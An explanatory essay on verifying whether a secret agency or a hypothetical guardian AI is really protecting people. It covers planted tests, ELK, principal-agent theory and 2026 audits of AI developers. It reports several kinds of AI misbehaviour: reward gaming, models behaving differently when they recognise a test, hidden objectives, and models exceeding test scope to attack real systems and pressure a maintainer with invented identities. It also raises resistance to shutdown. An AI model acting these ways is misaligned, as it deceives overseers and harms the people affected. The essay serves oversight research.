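Smaller differences are harder to detect. If a slightly careless agency would catch 70% of the threats, 40 detections in 50 tests multiply the odds that the agency is diligent by only 3.6. A principal who started at even odds would then be about 78% sure that the agency was diligent.

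Planted threats also help the principal estimate how many attacks people attempt. If tests with planted threats suggest that the agency stops 80% of attempts, and two attacks succeed in a year, there were probably about ten attempts. The estimate is rough because it is based on only two attacks, but it does not come from the agency. It leaves out people whom the agency deterred from trying.

Frequent tests also make small penalties effective. If inspectors plant 50 threats a year, an idle agency will miss 20 more of them than a diligent one. A penalty of more than $500 per missed test would therefore outweigh the $10,000 a year that an agency head gains by shirking. A penalty imposed only after a real disaster would have to be $1 million. An agency head who merely hopes for quiet years, like the impostors Foster and Young describe, cannot pass these tests by luck.

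Testing works only if the agency cannot tell the tests from real threats. Suppose an idle agency recognizes two-thirds of the tests and catches them all, but detects only 40% of the rest, which it treats like real threats. Its score is 2/3 + (1/3 × 40%) = 80%, the same as the diligent agency's.

A secret service is unusually good at recognizing false identities, since it creates them for its own officers. A fictitious extremist may have no school records, old friends or debts. The inspectors therefore have to build convincing histories and keep the details from the agency. This reverses the usual asymmetry, because the principal now knows something the agent does not. The inspectors also have to conceal the results from adversaries, who would like to know which threats the agency missed.

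Realistic tests can be dangerous and take officers away from real cases. Armed police may confront the actor, and officers may spend a week following a fictitious extremist instead of a real one. If inspectors reduce these risks by warning more people in advance, the agency is more likely to find out about the test.

An agency could detect every threat that inspectors plant by treating everyone as a suspect. Inspectors should therefore also plant harmless cases, such as a farmer buying fertilizer, and count how many the agency wrongly investigates. They can test for abuse by adding an invented celebrity to a surveillance database and seeing which officers look at the file without a reason.

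The detection rate applies only to the kinds of threat that inspectors stage. Imitating a customer who buys chemicals is much easier than imitating a foreign government's biological weapons program, and inspectors cannot test the agency against a method of attack that nobody has thought of.

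## Whether a guardian AI creates the same monitoring problem

Inspectors cannot stage a method of attack that nobody has thought of, but a machine far more capable than people might think of it first and prevent it. If people entrusted their safety to such a guardian AI, they would have to judge whether it was protecting them. The argument that they could not do so has four premises:

1. People do not see what the guardian does.
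2. When the guardian succeeds, nothing happens, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.
3. The guardian knows the threats better than anyone else, so people depend on it to tell them how many there were.
4. A guardian that neglected its task or pursued some other aim could produce the same reassuring evidence as a faithful one.

If all of these are true, people cannot tell a faithful guardian from an idle or self-serving one.

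An AI can be idle in this sense while busy with something else. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that divides a fixed capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task that raises its score on some measure. For example, a programming agent might use its capacity to pass performance evaluations without delivering the software its owner wanted. A guardian AI might similarly neglect biological threats while improving its score on something people can count.

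Only the claim that people do not see the guardian's work depends on secrecy. Opening every record would not show what would have happened without the guardian. The records might contain everything it knew about the threats, but people might need its help to interpret them. If people also could not follow its reasons for acting, seeing its work would tell them little.

### A protector that hides

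*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes 12 futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In one, a nearly all-knowing and all-powerful "protector god" AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny, and it hides so well that many people doubt it exists.

People in this future could not tell a faithful guardian from an idle one, or from no guardian at all. But the secrecy is a design choice. In another of Tegmark's futures, everybody knows that a "benevolent dictator" AI runs society. People there could ask it to account for its work, although they might not be able to verify the answer.

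Unlike an intelligence agency, which hides from adversaries, Tegmark's protector hides to preserve people's peace of mind. Some evidence suggests that knowing about an AI's role disturbs people. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ran a survey experiment in Britain on AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency made people trust the government more but feel less in control. Descriptions that stressed risks, such as dependence on AI that officials could not reverse, sharply reduced both trust and the feeling of control. A hidden guardian would spare people the feeling of losing control without giving them any more of it.

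The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a stronger reason for secrecy in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and that the physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in 1933. Szilard would struggle to persuade other physicists to stop publishing without explaining the danger, but explaining it would spread the knowledge. A government that banned the research could not safely tell the public why.

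A guardian that discovered such a technology would have the same difficulty. It might have to restrict some harmless-looking activity and refuse to explain why. But a self-serving guardian could also refuse, so people could not judge a guardian's motives from its refusal. Bostrom notes that critics might call a government dangerously unaccountable if it kept justifying draconian measures with secret information.

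Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He argues that states could stop them only by watching everyone closely enough to intercept anybody who began preparing an attack. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearers are doing and sends suspicious footage to human officers. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

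Other people and AI systems would watch the officers to prevent abuse. They could catch an officer who spied on a former partner, but they would be less likely to find a threat that the software had failed to flag, because no officer would have seen the footage. Overseers could check unflagged footage at random, but if the software had missed one plotter per million people, a sample of 10,000 people would have only a 1% chance of including one.

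Bostrom leaves open whether the world is vulnerable in this way and whether such surveillance would be worth its dangers. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He also warns that a global authority could become a single point of failure and be more prone than national governments to drift from the public interest. As one safeguard, he suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate, and showing each decision-maker only the information they need. This would make abuse harder, but it would not reveal how many catastrophes the system had prevented.

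### The diamond in the vault

People can lose track of what an AI is doing even if it hides nothing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera in the vault would show after each of many possible sequences of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI carries out the actions that lead to them.

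People can understand some sequences of actions, but many are far too complicated. One complicated sequence might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. People could read every action in both sequences and watch both videos, and still not know which sequence kept the diamond safe.

More cameras would help, especially if they watched one another. But Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on more sensors, because a sufficiently capable AI might find a plan that fools all of them. They would prefer to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. To predict what the camera would show after someone tampered with it, the AI must have worked out that the tampering would happen.

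It is difficult to train the AI to answer honestly. People can check its answers only in simple cases, where they know what happened. In those cases, an AI that reports what it has worked out gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe, so training rewards both equally. In a complicated case, the first would report the theft and the second would say that the diamond was safe. If the people who check the answers sometimes make mistakes, training would even favor the AI that predicts their beliefs, because it would reproduce their mistakes.

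This is the strongest support for the premise that a faithful guardian and an unfaithful one could produce the same evidence, but it shows only that this is possible. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for any case in which a training method might fail, and they think it plausible that an AI trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly.

A thief can take a diamond from the vault without anyone noticing, but survivors would notice a pandemic or a nuclear war. The vault example is therefore a better guide to harms that people could overlook, such as a guardian inventing threats to justify gathering more power.

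### What would be worse than with an agency

A guardian might have no rival to check its claims against. Reviewers could assess the NSA's phone records program partly because the FBI had investigated many of the same people. In another of Tegmark's futures, a "gatekeeper" AI exists to prevent anyone from creating a second superintelligence, so nobody could ever compare it with an equal. People would then depend even more on the guardian's own account of the threats.

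A guardian AI might also have no reviewer able to understand its work. David Anderson's team could follow what British intelligence officers had done because the officers were no cleverer than the team. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites legal scholars who see a basic contradiction in relying on people to monitor systems designed to outperform them. Other AI systems could monitor the guardian, but Kolt points out that they are susceptible to the same risks. If their involvement also led people to trust the guardian more, a failure could do more damage.

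Penalties would be useless after a catastrophe that killed everyone who could impose them. Such catastrophes raise the minimum stake in the same way as disasters that stay secret. If 90% of catastrophes left nobody to impose the penalty, the penalty would have to be ten times as large, and if all of them did, no penalty would be large enough.

Unlike the head of an intelligence agency, a guardian AI might survive a catastrophe that killed all humans. It would still have something to lose if it needed people to supply its electricity or repair its computers, but not if it were self-sufficient. The guardian's record would also be misleading, because anyone alive to examine it would find that humanity had never gone extinct.

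These problems apply fully only to extinction. For Bostrom, any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population counts as devastation, and most such events would leave plenty of people to hold a guardian to account.

People might be unable to dismiss the guardian even if they distrusted it. Kolt warns that shutting down an AI may cause serious losses when important work depends on it, and that some systems may be able to resist. Wuttke and colleagues add that governments lose expertise as they hand tasks to AI. If people had let their other defenses decay, dismissing the guardian would leave them exposed if it had been faithful and no safer if it had been idle. They would therefore have good reason to keep a guardian they did not trust.

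An off switch would help only if people knew when to use it. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw on economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's way in practice. People who have an off switch but don't know what the guardian is doing have only formal authority. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that this could affect whether a strategic AI shares the information people need to use the switch.

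Aghion and Tirole also found that an agent has less reason to learn about a problem if a well-informed principal is likely to overrule the agent's decision. A principal might therefore get better work by staying ignorant. The CIA managers who preferred not to know about MKULTRA gave their staff a similar freedom from being overruled.

### What would be better than with an agency

Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the CIA, but developers could run a simulated world twice, once with a copy of the guardian and once without it, to see what difference it made in that world. They could also collect evidence much faster than in real time. If the yearly risk of disaster were 1% with a diligent guardian and 2% with an idle one, 10,000 simulated years would produce about 100 disasters with the diligent guardian and about 200 with the idle one, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

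Simulations, however, have the same weaknesses as planted threats. They would include only threats their designers had imagined. Designers could ask the guardian for more, since it knows the threats best, but it would then be helping to design its own test. The guardian might also behave differently if it recognized a simulation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments in which AI models detected that researchers were evaluating them.

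Copies could partly make up for the lack of a rival. Carlier and Davidson (2020) note in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that copying an AI is easier than training another worker, which might increase competition. People could also question several copies separately and compare their answers. But copies would have the same faults, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement between systems from different developers.

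Inspecting an AI's internal workings could better distinguish a faithful guardian from an unfaithful one. Kolt points out that AI agents can keep detailed records of everything they do, and that developers can read the reasoning steps many of them write down. Researchers can also run experiments that would be impossible with people. In one, they built deceptive AI systems to test whether safety measures worked on them.

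The written reasoning may not match what actually determined the AI's behavior, so researchers also study its internal computations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes research on telling whether an AI predicts that the diamond will really stay in the vault or only appear to. The center also held a prize contest for ways to get honest answers. Its *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that used pairs of imaginary worlds with identical videos, in which the diamond was safe in one and stolen in the other. An AI that predicts what people would believe gives the same answer in both, so the strategy would reward an AI whose answers depend on what really happened.

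EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges that researchers do not yet have a reliable way to recover what an AI knows and they do not. But a reliable method would greatly weaken the case against a guardian, even if nobody could follow the guardian's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues observe that people could reject a plan that tampers with the camera without understanding how it does so, as long as they got an honest answer to a simple question.

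Honesty would not fully solve the monitoring problem, because an honest guardian could still be wrong about what would have happened without it, as British intelligence was wrong about Iraq's weapons.

A guardian AI's greatest potential advantage is that developers train its aims, whereas a government has to hire people who already have their own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this difference seemingly critical. If training worked perfectly, the guardian would gain nothing by shirking, so the minimum stake would be zero. It would then protect people even from a catastrophe that left nobody to punish it for failing.

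But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that developers will routinely specify the wrong aim, and that this is largely unavoidable. For example, OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The AI learned to circle the same targets to collect points and never finished the race.

The researchers compare this with an incomplete contract. A worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes will still walk around a vase in the way, knowing that other people would object to breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. A guardian trained only to prevent catastrophes might likewise ignore people's freedom, and one trained to win their approval might learn to reassure them. Even after years without a catastrophe, people could not tell from the guardian's record which aim it had learned.

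Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI might reveal its aims by how willingly it asks for human input. Suppose a guardian gains wider powers, worth 5 points to it, if it consults people before acting. A faithful guardian loses 1 point by consulting them, since they would seldom overrule it, but a self-serving one loses 10. Only the faithful guardian would then consult them.

A self-serving guardian could defeat this test by asking people only about decisions on which they already agreed with it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose that the test should cover what the AI asks about as well as how often it asks. People would find this difficult to judge if they did not know which decisions the guardian was making without them.

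### Does principal-agent theory fit AI?

Many researchers think that a guardian AI creates the same monitoring problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the gap between an AI's objectives and people's real ones as what economists call a principal-agent problem. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) goes further and argues that AI researchers' recent terms for secret disobedience, such as "covert subversion", describe behavior that economists had already defined.

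Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems gain influence by gaming whatever standards people set, until people lose control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this scenario does not fit the large economic literature on agents who fail their principals. In that literature, agents typically gain a modest amount at their principals' expense.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that human agents behave tolerably because institutions or rivals can catch and punish them. He objected that most of the principal-agent literature is irrelevant if nobody can do this to a powerful AI. The objection is especially serious for a guardian AI, which might face neither rivals nor penalties.

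Carlier and Davidson searched the literature and consulted economists to see who was right. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The models' conclusions also depend heavily on their assumptions, so results about managers and shareholders may not carry over to AI. Most models assume that courts will enforce contracts, which is implausible if people are too weak to punish the AI. Enforcement is more plausible if AI systems are about as intelligent as people, or if other powerful AI systems do the enforcing.

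They also argued that people would soon stop using AI systems they could not hold to a contract. One reader replied that this assumes part of what is in dispute. The argument is particularly weak for a guardian AI, because people might never notice that it had broken the contract.

Economic models also measure only part of the danger. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who uses ordinary earnings to buy a gun and later shoots the principal. The theory can estimate the earnings but does not cover the shooting. Carlier and Davidson suggest that the history of rulers killed by their own guards may be a closer parallel to many AI risks.

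Hanson answered that economists' models describe real relationships, in which principals often don't know what their agents can do. He thinks anyone who claims AI is radically different has to show why. That demand is reasonable for AI systems that work alongside people under ordinary laws, but a guardian far more capable than its principals is different by definition.

Kolt finds the theory more useful for identifying problems than for solving them. An AI may not care about money or prison. Developers could make it care about its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that contracts are supposed to remove. Many failures also result from incompetence, which better incentives would not fix.

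But incentives can sometimes work on AI. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) reports an experiment in which one program learned what share of the proceeds to offer another for solving mathematics problems. The second program had already learned to respond to such offers by choosing between a smaller and a larger language model. After 3,000 rounds, the first program settled on a share close to the one the theory predicted. However, people can check the answers to mathematics problems, so the experiment reveals little about contracts for preventing unseen disasters.

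*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) adds that a contract is an incentive only if the AI's behavior can change in response to it, and that researchers should measure this instead of assuming it. It also says designers can influence how much an AI cares about the future by deciding whether it keeps its memory and reputation between tasks. A guardian that kept neither would have little to lose.

Principal-agent theory therefore applies to what people can learn from a guardian AI's results and reports, whatever the AI's aims are. The part of the theory about rewards and penalties applies only if the AI responds to them.

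Imperfect knowledge of an AI's aims need not rule out using it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when it is rational to delegate to an AI whose values and abilities are uncertain. Being willing to delegate every possible decision requires both nearly perfect agreement on values and total trust. Total trust means that whenever people learn that the AI's estimate of a quantity is at least a certain amount, their own estimate is at least that high too. Entrusting humanity's survival to a guardian with unlimited powers comes close to delegating every possible decision.

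Delegating a limited task to an AI doesn't require it to fully share people's values. Suppose companies that make DNA receive 100,000 orders a year, ten of them for dangerous material. Human staff miss four of the ten and wrongly delay 200 harmless orders. An AI misses only one but wrongly delays 2,000, because it gives too little weight to customers' time. If a missed order does $1 million of damage on average and a delay costs $500, the staff's mistakes cost $4.1 million and the AI's cost $2 million, so the AI is the better choice.

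A guardian with such a limited task would also be easier to judge. Inspectors could place dangerous orders themselves and count how many the AI caught, and companies could use competing systems. Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend stricter limits on AI agents' authority when nobody can undo the effects of their work. When the results are hard to verify, they recommend either highly trusted agents or expensive oversight. Bostrom favors starting with partial measures, including closer monitoring of biological laboratories, but warns that they would protect against only some possible catastrophes.

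## What outsiders can verify about AI systems today

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are already in much the same position as a secret agency, although no guardian AI exists. They know more than anyone about how dangerous their systems are, they have commercial and security reasons to hide part of what they know, and the public learns most of the rest from their own reports. In 2026 outsiders checked several of these reports. Much of the evidence concerns Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, partly because it gave reviewers access, and a company that refused access would have produced fewer embarrassing findings.

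### Checking a company's account of its own risks

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also raised its estimate of one risk from chemical and biological weapons, and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Evidently, a safeguard can have a gap for most of a year without a visible disaster that would expose it.

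METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing.

They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

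This is like finding that a country is safe because few people are able to attack it. The conclusion may be right, but the security service deserves no credit for it, and it will stop being right once the attackers improve. Such a finding would give no reassurance about a guardian AI, which must be far more capable than people to do its job.

METR had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on whether AI could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used internally. METR (2026) thought the survey was too small and crude to reveal much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted it because other evidence, including METR's own tests, had since shown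 that the model could not do the work.

In both cases METR endorsed the company's conclusion but not the argument for it. The second point is more useful, and anyone who heard only that an independent reviewer had agreed with Anthropic would have missed it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic also wrote that AI had sped up its own research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Faster progress leaves everyone less time to check each model before a more capable one replaces it.

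*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Although the public wording was not false, a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3, and only someone with the private version could have known otherwise.

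To make its own estimate, METR had staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spend eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

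The public can check only part of the basis for this. Scores on an index that combines benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

Outside reviewers may see evidence that the public cannot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

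METR had secured the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. They had to take less on trust earlier in the year, when METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, with a few marked exceptions, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

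Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published benchmarks. That may be true, but METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another reviewer might have reached a different figure from the same files. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which would at least let a second group read the files.

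The secret evidence also bore on whether Anthropic should take further precautions, as its safety policy says it is supposed to do at certain thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

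### How independent is the reviewer?

METR took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to people at AI companies, some of whom work in the same research center. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Anthropic can also revoke whatever authority METR has over it.

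METR's reviewers have repeatedly criticized Anthropic in public, which partly addresses the complaint about social ties. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because even reviewers who are willing to criticize a company can't publish the result of a check it has canceled. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

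Even so, preparing to give an outsider access can reveal problems before the outsider reads anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The next month, while gathering transcripts to show METR, it found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

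Outsiders have also tested a company's safeguards directly. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

### A model too dangerous to release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release, saying it was too good at hacking. It gave selected organizations access to the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. This program, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million of free use.

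A skeptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* pointed out that Anthropic was announcing a powerful model that other people could not evaluate. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did test it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones. However, Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether it could attack well-defended systems.

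Epoch AI, a research group, then gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished finding flaws in software from writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of those flaws. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

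The benefit to defenders was harder to establish. In April, the number of serious flaws on record across 21 well-known organizations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that the newest models, including Mythos Preview, had done the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

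Suppose the organizations would have found 100 flaws in an ordinary month and found 362 in May. If an older model with the same budget would have found 300, the new model accounts for 62 of the 262 extra flaws and the money accounts for the other 200. Nobody has published a comparison of the two models on the same budget. One hint comes from curl, widely used and heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

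Curl is an extreme case because few flaws were left to find. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this work were probably raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws mattered.

A repaired flaw is still much better evidence than a foiled plot. Other programmers can examine it, and researchers could give an older model the same code and budget to see what it finds. But nobody knows how many attacks the repairs prevented, because that depends on which flaws criminals would have found themselves.

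### Weaknesses nobody may describe

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two advances in attacking cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. One was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other was an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could explain them and outside experts could examine the work.

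On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had informed the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public.

This resembles the predicament Bostrom imagined for Szilard, in which explaining the danger could help to create it. But the public has more than the companies' word. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. This confirmation is not fully independent, because the agency learned of the finding from an ally, but the agency has its own experts and a reputation to lose.

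Both companies also moved up their own switch to newer cryptographic standards to the first half of 2027, which takes money and effort that an empty announcement would not. The reassurance about timing is harder to test than the discovery, because an outsider would need to know how quickly someone else could find and use the same weaknesses.

### When the model knows it is a test

Developers can test copies of an AI far more often than inspectors can stage threats for a security service, but AI models are fairly good at recognizing tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given a random example of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

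Recognizing a test can change how an AI model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found causal evidence that models acted covertly less often when they recognized a test, so some of the improvement may have come from the model recognizing that it was being tested.

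Both studies used models that are now long outdated, and there is little reason to expect newer models to be worse at spotting tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its own case that the company's models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

A model can also behave worse because it thinks it is in a test. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a setup mistake, the computer was online and the targets were real. Observers may therefore overestimate a model's safety when it behaves well in a test it recognizes, or overestimate how dangerous its intentions are when it attacks targets it believes are simulated.

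AISI saw something similar when it tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. The model was asked to retrieve data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organizations. In one case, it invented identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

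Nine in 43 is 21%, and allowing for chance, the true rate for that test is probably between 11% and 35%. An overseer of a secret agency could not watch one officer carry out 43 identical assignments to get a similar figure. But the figure is for a model without its usual safeguards against hacking, and it does not explain why the model acted as it did.

People could still disagree about what Claude was trying to do in the earlier incidents, even though the transcripts recorded what it did. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty setup and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked back that position, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, conceded that it could have handled the letter better.

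### Looking for a hidden aim

Researchers hope to settle such disagreements through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test so far of whether this can reveal a model's aim. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from the software that graded it, even where this made its answers worse. They then asked four teams, who did not know about this training, to find out what was wrong with the model.

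The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's internal workings and training data. They used interpretability and other methods, such as searching the data and provoking odd behavior. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and it failed.

That is encouraging, because a model might plausibly pick up such an aim by accident. But the teams knew that something was wrong, and documents in the training data contained clues to it. An auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model cannot tell whether the model has no hidden aim or the methods missed it. Four attempts on a single model are also far too few to show how often auditors miss a hidden aim. Planting many different aims in many models would give that rate, much as planted threats do for an agency.

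Interpretability can therefore already help an auditor find some undesirable aims, but it cannot certify that a model has none. The experiment also suggests that what auditors can see may matter as much as their skill.

### Auditors by the end of the year

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement sets deadlines for a voluntary accord that the six companies signed with President Trump in September. The companies are also to form internal safety teams, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

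These deadlines do not settle what the auditors may see or publish. Within a few months, METR worked at Anthropic on three quite different sets of terms:

| Arrangement | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October review of misalignment risk | The internal version of the company's report | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| November assessment of research speed | Interviews and extensive internal data | Could redact; removed most of the key evidence |
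| Staff inside the company, announced in October | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | No veto over risk analysis |

Anthropic announced the last of these on October 15. It had given six METR staff access, work computers and desks, according to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026). Amodei has urged other leading AI companies to do the same, and has compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisor, a company that chooses its own auditor can usually replace it. The standards due in January concern the companies' internal controls, so auditors may have to negotiate their access with each company.
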